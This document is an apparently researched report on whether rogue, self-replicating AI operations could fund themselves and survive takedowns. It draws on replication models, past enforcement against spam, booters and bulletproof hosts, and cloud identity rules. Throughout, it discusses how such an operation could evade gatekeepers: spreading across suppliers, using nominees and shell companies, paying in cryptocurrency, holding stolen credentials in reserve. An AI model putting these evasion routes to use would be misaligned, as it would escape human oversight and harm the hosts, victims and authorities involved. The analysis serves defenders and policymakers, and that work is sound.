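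Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a population of servers that faces this problem. The servers share freely licensed videos, and each pays its own rent of €98 a month in Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, a server uses fixed rules, with no language model, to decide whether to extend its lease, copy itself or, if it is about to run out of time, send its money to another server. The researchers ran the real program against simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and a hosting market.

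In one simulation run, the first server received €10,000 and no server earned anything afterwards. The population grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. In a second run, servers received random and unequal payments. Over 510 days, 268 servers started and 190 expired, and after the initial growth the population stayed between about 40 and 80. Most servers were short-lived, but a well-funded minority kept producing new ones.

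The second run is evidence that a population can tolerate heavy losses, but not that it could cover its own costs. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent, partly because about half of the payments got lost in the simulated network. They also switched income off whenever the population reached 60, because their computer could not handle many more. The losses came from servers running out of money, not from a gatekeeper removing them.

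Because the rich minority matters so much, the effect of enforcement probably depends on which instances gatekeepers find. Random removals would mostly hit instances that were never going to copy themselves. If the highest-earning instances are also the most visible, enforcement would do more damage than closing the same number of accounts at random.

Larger reserves are not always an advantage either. Some of the simulated servers inherited a more cautious rule and saved more money before copying themselves. The less cautious half produced about 50% more offspring per day while income was flowing, and the cautious half survived no better when it stopped, probably because the pauses were short. Under enforcement, saving for longer is also riskier, because the host may close the account before the instance has spent the money on a successor.

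### When one supplier serves every copy

The calculations so far treat each removal as a separate event. Copies that share a host, a bank or a payment method can all disappear on the same day. Hermann and Pfaffelhuber (2018), in *Markov branching processes with disasters*, analysed populations that suffer such shared losses, with bacteria under antibiotics as one application. Applied to a lineage of AI copies, their result is that long-run survival is possible only if

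b – d > s × ln(1/p)

where b is the number of new copies that each copy starts per day, d the rate at which copies are lost one by one, s the number of sweeps per day (a sweep hits all copies at once), p the chance that any given copy survives a sweep, and ln the natural logarithm.

Suppose sweeps come once a month on average and each removes 90% of copies. Spread evenly over the month, those removals would be a loss of 3% a day. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.077, however, so the lineage needs a surplus of 7.7% a day to withstand the sweeps. These sweeps do more than twice the damage of separate removals at the same average rate, because the survivors of each sweep have to multiply tenfold to restore the lineage to its earlier size.

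A fast-growing lineage could still survive this. The ten-day instances in the example have a surplus of about 13% a day, enough in theory to withstand monthly sweeps that remove up to 98% of them. In practice, the lineage would have to grow fiftyfold between sweeps. A lineage limited to 20 instances has a 12% chance of losing all of them in a single 90% sweep. If p is zero because every copy depends on the same supplier, the lineage is certain to die out, however fast it grows.

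Criminals do share suppliers on this scale. Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026) describes how RedVDS rented cheap Windows servers to many criminals until Microsoft and police disrupted it. In one month, more than 2,600 of its virtual machines sent phishing messages to Microsoft customers, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft shuts down RedVDS cybercrime subscription service*. RedVDS had cloned all its machines from one Windows image, and Microsoft found that this left technical fingerprints defenders could use to recognise them. If copies of an AI set up every server with the same script, defenders might be able to recognise those servers in the same way, even at different hosts.

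Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers have similar weaknesses. They can rent from only one hosting marketplace, so an outage there would stop them all from renewing or copying themselves. Every server also checks one online code store each minute and installs whatever it finds, without verifying who wrote it. Whoever took over that store could shut down all the servers with one update.

A second supplier greatly reduces the risk of a complete cut-off if the two suppliers act independently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of cutting the operation off in any given week, and the operation needs a week to recover. The chance of a complete cut-off within a year is 93% with one supplier and about 12% with two. Hyperdimensional describes a scenario in which swarms of agents are spread over dozens of cloud companies. If those companies acted independently, the chance of a complete cut-off would be negligible.

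But suppliers that look separate may act on the same information. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the output of its model Claude. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. At one of the companies, however, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic linked the accounts, and Anthropic gave technical indicators to other AI companies and cloud providers. The case shows that at least human resellers with paying customers can replace accounts by the thousand. A self-funding operation would also need each account to earn back its cost, which the case does not show.

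Hyperdimensional raises a more drastic kind of shared removal. If agents had to carry an identifier tied to their model, authorities could respond to serious crimes by barring every ownerless copy of that model from the legal economy. In the condition above, p would fall close to zero for copies that rely on legal suppliers, whichever suppliers they use. No such identification system exists, and the operation could try to get around one by switching models or hiding what it is.

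### Stolen computing

An operation that steals computing power pays no rent, so it is limited by how soon the victim notices rather than by the price of an account. It can copy itself without ever reaching the second level described by Qu and colleagues.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, define the Stealth of a means of attack as the chance that it still works in the next period if the attacker uses it now, and its Persistence as the chance that it still works if the attacker does not use it. A stolen cloud password may have high Persistence and low Stealth, since the victim might overlook the theft for months but will probably notice a large bill once the attacker uses the account.

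In the worked example, Stealth replaces account life. Without the computing bill, an instance keeps all $60 a day. If finding the next victim and breaking in costs $130 in effort and failed attempts, each theft has to last 2.17 days on average, which requires a daily Stealth of about 54%. The operation can raise Stealth by using less of the victim's computing, but then it earns less. Failed attempts can also make theft expensive. Сизов (2026) reported in *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* that one autonomous AI hacker spent two weeks trying to steal model access from the search company Perplexity and got nothing.

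Axelrod and Iliev show that an attacker who gains about the same from each use should start at once and continue for as long as possible. That fits an operation with daily running costs. They also find that waiting is better when Stealth is low, Persistence is high and a few occasions matter far more than the rest. For a rogue operation, the day after a large takedown would be such an occasion, so it might keep a few stolen passwords unused as a reserve. These passwords would not appear in gatekeepers' records of suspicious activity.

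Theft may also become easier as an operation grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's model (*Ecology of AI Agents*, 2026), agents break into computers together and share what they discover, so a larger group is more likely to succeed. After each success, the group adds a fixed number of new agents per member, and in every round it loses a fixed fraction of its members. The group grows only if its chance of success, multiplied by the number of agents added per member, exceeds the fraction lost.

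In one illustration, the group needs a 20% chance of success to maintain its size. A group of 16 agents has a 10% chance, so it shrinks. The chance reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and any larger group grows. A takedown could therefore work without catching every agent. If it cut a group of 1,000 to below 463, the rest would dwindle without another takedown, provided the gatekeepers kept up the normal rate of removals.

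Crawley and Tanaka chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism and do not claim that any real population is near such a threshold. The result is very sensitive to how much agents gain from working together. In the illustration, doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. If the gain were about twice as large, the same formula would give a threshold of 86 agents instead of 463. The model also assumes that a large group loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. If defenders find large groups more easily, growth would slow or stop at some size, as it does for the lineage that settles at 23.

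## What happened when payment firms, hosts and registrars cut off criminals

Whether a self-funding operation survives depends largely on how long its accounts last and what replacements cost. Nobody has measured either for a rogue AI operation, but researchers have good evidence about human criminals. Between 2009 and 2023, card networks, domain registrars and police cut off online pharmacies, sellers of pirated software and attack-for-hire websites. In several cases, researchers were already collecting data at the time. These were natural experiments in which nobody chose the targets at random, so other events may explain part of each change.

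### Three banks behind most of the spam

Much of the spam email sent in 2010 advertised pills, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. The spammer rarely owned the shop and usually worked on commission for an affiliate program, a business that designed the websites, took the payments and arranged delivery. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced this trade from the email to the parcel in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, visited the sites, worked out which affiliate program each site belonged to and placed more than 100 orders. The issuer of their payment cards then helped them identify the banks that received the money.

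The 76 orders with usable payment records went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam advertising them.

Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian registrar, NauNet, having registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But spammers could easily have left NauNet, because roughly 900 accredited registrars sold domains with generic endings such as .com, and many domains cost less than $1 in bulk. Thousands of companies rented out servers, and a bulletproof host might charge as little as $30 a month for a virtual one. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged each chokepoint by the cost of switching as well as the number of suppliers.

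Switching banks was much harder. To accept cards, a shop needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects the customer's money through a network such as Visa and is liable for refunds if the shop disappears. Few banks knowingly accepted such risky merchants. Opening an account directly took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide one in under five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study and saw many programs change banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

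Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the listed banks. They expected a modest number of test purchases to update the list faster than shops could open new accounts.

### Closing merchant accounts

Within about a year, brand owners were trying something similar. A software company, for example, could buy a pirated copy of its own product, find out which bank had taken the payment and complain to the card network. The network then told the bank to act or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the results in *Priceless* (2012). Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints.

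In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then looked at their next order with the same program, comparing accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that had gone out of use for other reasons.

| Where the next payment went | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
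| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

After a complaint, a program usually lost its bank but stayed in business. However, the totals don't show how the two trades differed. Among software sellers, 18% of accounts without a complaint had no further successful order, compared with 38% of those with one. Among pharmacies, the shares were 18% without a complaint and 13% with one. The numbers are small (only 16 software accounts drew complaints), and some programs had learned to recognise test buyers, so they may have refused the researchers while still serving everyone else.

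Statements from the software sellers support the idea that complaints hurt them badly. In late November 2011, an affiliate program called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close until it found another. Soon afterwards, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software affiliate programs had closed.

McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one large software manufacturer. It pursued every program and every replacement account, so any bank that took on a software pirate could expect a complaint almost immediately. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable. The manufacturer may also have been lucky, because a Latvian bank used by several software sellers was caught up in a banking crisis that same month.

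Losing an account also costs money. Banks that accept risky merchants often hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and the merchant will probably forfeit it if the bank closes the account. Suppose a shop sells $1,000 of goods a day, loses each account and the money held back after 30 days, and needs five days to open another. Every 35 days it collects $27,000 instead of $35,000, a loss of 23%. If opening a new account takes three weeks, the loss is 47%. A spare account at another bank would close the gap and cut the loss to 10%, which may be why a pharmacy program called 33Drugs kept accounts at several banks at once.

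Older accounts have more money at stake. After 180 days, the same shop would have $18,000 in holdbacks. McCoy and colleagues report that large programs could lose more than $1 million this way.

### Ways around the card networks

Some programs disguised what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the right one. Visa then tightened its rules for pharmacies. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70% of pharmacy payments carried a wrong code, such as the one for grocery stores. One program that sold software took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Such accounts tend to be short-lived, because disguising sales breaks the card network's rules and anyone can report it.

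A complaint about counterfeits, by contrast, had to come from the brand's owner, so two programs selling software kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and selling only other brands.

Other programs tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned new customers to confirm their orders, and some demanded a photo ID or a prescription. The checks protected the accounts but reduced sales. After one program began asking for ID, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

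A few programs stopped taking cards and offered Western Union transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin instead. Software sellers had little success with PayPal and Bitcoin, presumably because shoppers in 2012 could find another shop that took cards.

Cryptocurrency later worked better for criminals whose customers were willing to use it. Booters are websites that charge a fee, starting at a few dollars a month, to knock other websites offline by flooding them with traffic, known as a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) recounts that PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which significantly reduced their revenue and prompted them to switch to cryptocurrency. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) also found that a payment intervention limited booters'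 ability to accept money and made doing so riskier. Losing PayPal therefore hurt booters, as losing cards hurt the software sellers, but booters had a usable alternative in cryptocurrency.

### Domain names

Spammers used many Chinese .cn domains in 2009 because the domains had recently sold for one yuan (about 15 US cents) and buyers needed few documents. On 14 December 2009, the organisation that runs .cn began requiring paper documentation, and the lowest reported price rose to about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) compared domain registrations and spam before and after the change.

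Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost at once, and by mid-January they were registering Russian .ru domains at the old rate. They kept using .cn domains in their emails for about six weeks, probably because they had a stockpile. The total volume of spam did not fall.

A more selective measure did more damage but covered few of the domains. In September 2010, the large registrar eNom agreed to suspend illegal pharmacies identified by LegitScript, a company that verifies online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues listed 14,286 .com pharmacy domains that had appeared in spam that autumn, of which eNom had registered 1,223. By late January, eNom had suspended 825 of them (67%). Owners had transferred another 151 to other registrars, including 100 that belonged to a single affiliate program and moved within three days. But 91% of the domains on the list were with other registrars, so eNom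 could not have suspended them.

Most of the suspensions also came late. eNom carried them out on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers last saw the domains in spam. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of one spam network in which the average domain stayed in use for less than six days. Suspending a domain that a spammer has already abandoned does the spammer almost no harm, and the same would be true of an AI operation that changed domains every week.

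### Police seizures of booters

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains from 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues were well placed to measure the effect because some of them had worked with the police on the operation. For two years they had visited booters every Monday to record each site's own count of its attacks. They also had independent attack records from a security company and two networks of decoy machines.

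Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. The new domains mostly had nearly the same names as the old ones but together attracted 80–90% fewer visits. Weekly attacks fell by 18–50%, depending on the data source, and recovered within about six weeks. If attacks were down by 30% for the whole six weeks, the seizures prevented about as many as would normally occur in 13 days. This may be an overestimate, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

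In May 2023, police seized another 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. All 11 returned, and the researchers found no significant effect on the number of attacks. The booters took a median of 42 hours to return, up from 19 in December, but the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two. They had also begun to move away from American registrars, which had registered 88% of the domains seized in December and 69% of those seized in May.

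The December seizures removed half of the booters, but the attacks that booters reported fell by only 18%. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of reported attacks, survived both rounds. New small booters then made up for the ones that had closed. Customers could find them easily, since about a quarter of the visitors to seized sites already knew of more than one booter.

Besides seizing domains, the police arrested several operators, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Earlier, from December 2017 to June 2018, the agency had spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning British users that booters were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for those six months while attacks on other countries rose, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

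Seizures have continued. Police took 27 booters offline in December 2024, and the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of nine websites in another round.

### A bulletproof host with thin profits

Dutch and Thai police shut down the bulletproof host MaxiDed in May 2018 and seized seven years of business records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses those records to look for chokepoints in MaxiDed's supply chain.

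MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that they rented from ordinary hosting companies. It owned no network and took 20% of each sale. Many offers stated which abuses the customer could commit, such as sending spam or scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but the merchants could have moved to any of the others. Only about 20% of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer ever sold.

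The hosting companies would have had difficulty recognising these customers. Earlier detection methods looked for blocks of network addresses that a host had officially assigned to a reseller. Noroozian and colleagues checked a sample of MaxiDed's servers at reputable hosts and found that 76% had no record of such an assignment. Complaints about these servers would have counted against the host as a whole, and its legitimate traffic would have diluted them.

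MaxiDed still had two weak points. Two merchants supplied 89% of the abuse-tolerant packages, although investigators could hardly have identified them without the seized records. Its profit was also small, well under $280,000 on revenue of $3.4 million over seven years, so a 9% rise in costs would have wiped it out unless MaxiDed raised its prices.

Payments were a weak point for some years but became less of one. MaxiDed offered 23 payment methods over its lifetime. It began having difficulty using PayPal in 2015 and had stopped using it by early 2018. By then it accepted several cryptocurrencies, and Noroozian and colleagues conclude that this left little scope for disrupting its payments.

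MaxiDed, a "bulletproof" hosting provider, charged 40–54% more than the price of a similar ordinary server. Customers were mainly paying for permission to use the server for abuse, not for protection against shutdown. They paid in advance and got no refund if the underlying host shut the server down, so most rented for short periods and treated servers as disposable.

A mark-up of this size would matter to an AI operation with a narrow margin. In the earlier example, an instance earned $60 a day and paid $30 for computing. If it paid 50% more for computing, its margin would fall from $30 to $15 a day, and it would need 8.67 days instead of 4.33 to fund a successor. Renting from a tolerant host would therefore be worthwhile only if accounts there lasted at least twice as long as elsewhere.

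### The chokepoints compared

| | Card payments | Domain names | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Three banks for over 95% of spam-advertised goods | About 900 registrars for generic endings | Thousands of hosts, of which MaxiDed's merchants used 394 |
| Cost of switching | Days or weeks, plus any money the bank keeps | A few dollars at most, and a few minutes | From about $30 a month, available on demand |
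| Recovery after a cut-off | Most programs found another bank, but many software sellers closed | Booters that came back typically took one or two days | Customers could rebuild on another server, but nobody measured how long this took |

The figures for suppliers and switching costs mostly date from 2010 to 2012. Bulletproof hosting has changed again since MaxiDed closed. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that the dominant providers have disappeared and many newcomers now compete for their customers. If so, investigators have more hosts to find, but each one probably matters less.

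### Why the scarcest service matters most

These results support a strong argument that chokepoints work. An online business needs all of its services at once, so gatekeepers can stop it from trading by cutting off just one that it can't replace. A pharmacy could buy a new domain for a dollar and a new server for $30, but neither was any use without one of a handful of banks.

Enforcement at such a chokepoint is also cheap. A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars and can close an account that took weeks to open and may hold a large sum. The software campaign suggests that a determined complainant can nearly shut down a whole trade this way. Banks stop accepting a type of customer once they expect trouble from it, so the complainant doesn't have to pursue every bank.

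A replacement domain or account may be worth much less than the original, even if criminals can get one quickly. A booter with a new domain was back online within hours, but most of its visitors did not follow. Measures that protect an account from investigators, such as asking customers for photo ID, also drive away buyers. An operation that survives every takedown can therefore still earn too little to pay for its servers.

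An AI would have no obvious advantage over a human when applying to a bank. It could complete the application in seconds, but the bank would still take days to review it. Automation also wouldn't save much time in setting up a seized website again, because people can already do it within a couple of hours of registering a new domain.

### Displacement

The main objection is that the crime moves elsewhere. Spammers moved from .cn to .ru, and the volume of spam did not change. Pharmacies moved to new banks, and booters moved to new domains and to cryptocurrency. The software campaign is the clearest exception, but it depended on one company with the money and motivation to keep complaining, and few types of crime have an opponent like that.

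Almost half of the booters seized in December 2022 never returned, and the rest lost most of their visitors, so the chokepoint was often decisive against individual operators. The market still recovered, because customers continued to want attacks and other people were ready to sell them.

The result for individual operators is more relevant to rogue AI if there are only a few operations and nobody is waiting to replace them, while the market result is more relevant if one operation can start many separate businesses under different names. Closing half of those businesses might then do the operation little lasting harm, because the remaining ones could replace them, as new booters did. This would work only if the businesses did not share a bank or a wallet.

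Displacement can also be worth causing for its own sake. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the study by Vu and colleagues, argues that it would be a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of an easy tool for teenagers. It describes the aim as a market that never feels stable. This makes sense for human customers, since many teenagers will give up if an attack becomes hard to buy. An AI operation that relies on crime to fund its running costs would be more like the committed criminals.

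### What carries over to an AI operation

The card networks were the tightest chokepoint in these studies, but they matter only to a business that sells to the public. An operation that steals or extorts cryptocurrency needs no merchant account. It also sells nothing, so investigators cannot make a test purchase to find out where the money goes. They would have to rely on victims to report the wallet address or bank account they paid.

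The receiving account can still be a chokepoint if a victim pays by bank transfer, but if he pays in cryptocurrency, the operation could spend it directly with suppliers such as MaxiDed. The best evidence that payment controls constrain criminals therefore applies least to these crimes.

Domains would also matter less to an operation that contacts victims by email or works through a freelance marketplace, because it mainly needs accounts with those services. A booter or pharmacy needs an address that customers can find again. None of these studies measured how quickly a criminal can replace such an account.

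Hosting is the exception, because losing it could hinder an AI more than it hindered spammers. A shop's website can run on almost any computer, and in 2010 criminals could rent access to a thousand hacked machines for about $200 if the machines were in Western countries, or $5–10 if they were in Asia. A frontier-level model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, as noted earlier, so most hacked home computers could not run one. Far fewer companies rent out suitable machines than ordinary servers, and the machines cost much more, so each takedown would probably cost the operation more. These constraints matter less if the operation uses a smaller model or a hosted one.

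The fear of arrest that deters human operators would not deter an AI. The December 2022 seizures came with criminal charges against six people in the United States and an arrest in Britain. The next day, someone wrote in one booter's chat channel that the income was "risky and unsustainable" and mentioned that more police action was coming. At least some of the 23 booters that never returned probably could have done so but chose not to. An AI operation has no staff to frighten, so a smaller share would probably give up. Its human helpers could still be frightened, and if the one whose name was on the bank account quit, the operation would need a new helper and a new account.

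The long-term effect of repeated takedowns is harder to predict. Booter operators set up new sites faster in May than in December, and an AI operation could share what it learned from each takedown with all its copies at once. But practice did not protect the software sellers, because the manufacturer kept finding their new accounts.

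## What the law requires of those who sell computing, accounts and companies

When a rogue AI operation loses a server, it has to rent another. How long that takes and how much it costs depend partly on what the seller must ask a new customer. American cloud companies often ask for very little. In January 2024 the US government proposed making them verify their foreign customers, but it has apparently never adopted the rule. Since then, technology companies have begun to open accounts and sell domains directly to AI agents, under contracts that hold a human responsible for everything the agent does.

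### The American proposal for cloud customers

The proposal goes back to an executive order of January 2021, which directed the Department of Commerce to write identity rules for cloud companies. Three years later, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a draft. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explained that foreign attackers were hard to track because they rented American servers and quickly moved to new ones, and that foreign resellers might not know who their customers were.

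Cloud companies told the department that they had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method. An AI with cryptocurrency could supply both to any host that accepts cryptocurrency.

The draft would require much more. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an unofficial copy of the text, a provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, street address, telephone number, email address and source of payment, and the places from which the customer will use the service, before opening an account. The provider would also have to record the network addresses the customer connects from, verify the customer's identity through documents or in other ways, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

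The draft would require these checks for purchases of any size, and even for free trials. It covers rented virtual servers as well as whole machines, as long as customers can install software they choose. It would probably not cover a company that sells only access to a hosted model, because the customers send requests to software that the company has chosen.

The largest gap is for American customers. The provider would have to use reasonable diligence to confirm that the customer and all the owners behind it are "U.S. persons", but would then have nothing further to do. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. An operation with a genuine American nominee could pass this check.

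A company with foreign owners would find the rule harder to avoid, because the provider must also identify its beneficial owners. The draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. If five people each hold 20%, none of them qualifies through ownership alone, so the provider has to find out who controls the company. If an AI controls it, there may be no beneficial owner. Read literally, the draft would then exempt an American company, because it would have no foreign beneficial owners. But a careful provider would probably refuse a company that could not name anyone in charge, and the draft requires a "sound basis" for verifying who the customer is.

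Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that they follow good security practices against abuse, so a large cloud company might never have to ask for a passport. That could be a reasonable trade if its abuse team closes criminal accounts quickly, because how long an account lasts matters to an operation as much as its price.

The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers from a country where many people use American servers for attacks. A foreign reseller that knowingly served criminals would be an obvious target. An AI itself could not be a target, because the draft defines a person as an individual or an organisation.

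### Would identity checks for cloud accounts work?

Some commenters on the plan thought it would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. Others warned that the special restrictions would send foreign customers to foreign competitors. A rogue AI operation could also use those competitors, since the draft covers only services that Americans own or that run on American territory.

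A check that criminals can get past can still be useful, because getting past it costs money. In the earlier worked example, a new instance cost $130, and a lineage whose instances lasted ten days stopped growing once that cost reached $300, so the check would have to add $170. One poster on RentAHuman offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. If a verified cloud account cost the same, a new instance would cost $280, and each instance would still earn enough to fund 1.07 successors. The check alone would not quite stop the growth, but it would if hosts also closed accounts after nine days instead of ten.

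Identity records also link accounts to each other. If an operation opens 20 accounts in one nominee's name, a host that catches one can find the other 19 by searching for that name, and police can ask other hosts to do the same. If hosts recorded only email addresses, investigators would have to link the accounts through payments or technical traces. To prevent its accounts from being linked by name, the operation would need more nominees, any of whom could inform on it.

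### Where the proposal stands

A copy of AGORA collected in March 2025 listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg later summarised the Commerce Department's 2026 regulatory agenda, including completed and withdrawn rules, and did not mention the cloud proposal. This doesn't prove that the department has dropped it, since the summary covers only rules that affect international trade.

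The customer checks still seem to have a legal basis. They rest on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, and the president extended the national emergency behind those powers to 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). So the government could presumably finish the rule without a new law from Congress.

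The draft would also make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. This part has a weaker basis, because it follows an instruction in a second executive order, issued in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The reports would hardly affect a rogue operation that downloads a model somebody else has trained.

The amounts are also far out of its range. The 2023 order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen would need about 200 years at full speed to reach the threshold.

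### A computing threshold in force since November 2026

The United States now has a rule on renting out AI chips remotely, but it is part of the effort to keep advanced computing from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries, but companies there could get around this by renting the same chips in a data centre abroad.

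Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there. Supply is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting these customers between linked sites.

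Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of a more powerful chip.

| H100s rented | Total processing performance | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
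| 8 | 126,000 | 1.1% |
| 16 | 253,000 | 2.1% |
| 72 | 1,140,000 | 9.5% |
| 760 | 12,000,000 | 100% |

Even 72 GPUs, enough for some of the larger frontier-level models, would use less than a tenth of the limit. The limit applies to the total that a data centre supplies to companies from the listed countries, so a small customer from one of them could in theory push the data centre over it. Customers from other countries don't count towards the limit, however many chips they rent.

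Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate whether a customer has any direct or indirect owner in a listed country, and as a side effect this could still lead them to a shell company that cannot explain who owns it. But the rule is meant to identify Chinese companies, and a data centre would have little reason to look further if a nominee came from an unlisted country.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An operation with a shell company in Malaysia would find it harder to buy such chips from abroad, but it could rent them or buy them somewhere else.

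The thresholds and the proposed identity check would apply to an operation that rents sixteen H100s to run a downloaded model as follows.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check for foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never adopted | Yes, if the named customer or an owner is foreign |
| Report on training large models | Proposed in 2024, and the order behind it revoked | No, because the operation trains nothing |
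| Licence for chips rented out remotely | In force since 19 November | Not for this purchase alone, which is about 2% of the threshold |

Only a check with no minimum, like the one in the 2024 draft, would cover an operation that needs just a few servers, but it would also burden every student who wants to try out a server.

### Bank accounts, wallets and domain names

Banks have been required to verify customers' identities for much longer than cloud companies have, and they generally check every customer, whatever the account balance. Software has no identity document to show, so Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to avoid banks and rely on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency.

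Like a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange that holds customers' money has accounts and can verify who opens them. A self-held wallet has no account, and no provider that a law could require to check identities. Anyone, including a program, can generate a secret key and start to receive money. The law can reach that money only when it passes through a business, such as when the owner sells it on an exchange or pays a hosting company.

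The 2024 draft would have created a record at this second point by requiring cloud companies to collect foreign customers' payment details, including wallet addresses. Most blockchains are public, so investigators could use an address to find other payments from the same wallet, and perhaps the exchange that first supplied the money, though the address alone does not identify anyone.

A growing number of suppliers also let agents pay without a bank. Qu and colleagues mention two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and two payment systems, AP2 and x402, that let software authorise purchases.

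Domain registrars collect contact details, which help police only if they are accurate and accessible. Many commenters on the cloud proposal wanted the Department of Commerce to help investigators get registrars' records, which had become harder to obtain since the European Union's data protection law took effect. The details show only who the buyer claimed to be. A registrar can suspend a domain without knowing who owns it, so the lack of a reliable name hinders an arrest more than a takedown.

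### Why software cannot be the customer

An AI can fill in a form and click "accept", but this does not make it a party to the contract. American law on electronic transactions treats a program that makes a deal as an "electronic agent", a tool whose actions bind the person using it. The payments company Stripe (2026) relies on this idea in its developer terms, which state that customers are legally bound by purchases their agents make and must be adults able to sign contracts.

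The law deals with harm in the same way. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. The court did not treat the chatbot as a legal actor. Qu and colleagues expect this approach to be harder to apply to an agent that has rewritten its own strategies and produced several generations of copies, because its behaviour may no longer have much to do with what the developer built.

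An AI that controlled a company would have much less need for legal status of its own, because the company could own property, hold accounts and sign contracts. But someone has to set the company up, and it normally needs human directors.

Legal scholars have debated whether a company could continue to exist after its last human member had left. If it could, an AI might be left with a legal identity that no nominee could take back. The company would still need a bank, a hosting provider and a registrar willing to deal with it, and any of them could ask it to name a living person in charge. A company without people would therefore be most useful for dealing with suppliers that ask only for a registration number.

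An operation might do better with a company that has one real but inattentive director. His name would satisfy the bank, and for a small fee he might sign whatever the software prepared. This needs no new legal theory but carries the usual risks of relying on a nominee.

### Limited personality for agents

Some of these problems would disappear if agents had the limited legal status that Qu and colleagues discuss. They present it as a practical measure and do not suggest that an AI has human rights. Courts can order a company to pay for damage because the company exists in law and owns assets. A self-funding agent also owns assets in practice, and limited legal status would give a victim something to sue.

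People could use such agents to avoid paying for harm. Suppose a developer releases an agent, collects $50,000 of its profits and leaves $5,000 in its wallet. The agent then defrauds customers of $200,000. If the agent alone were liable, the victims would recover at most $5,000, or 2.5% of their losses, and the developer would keep the $50,000.

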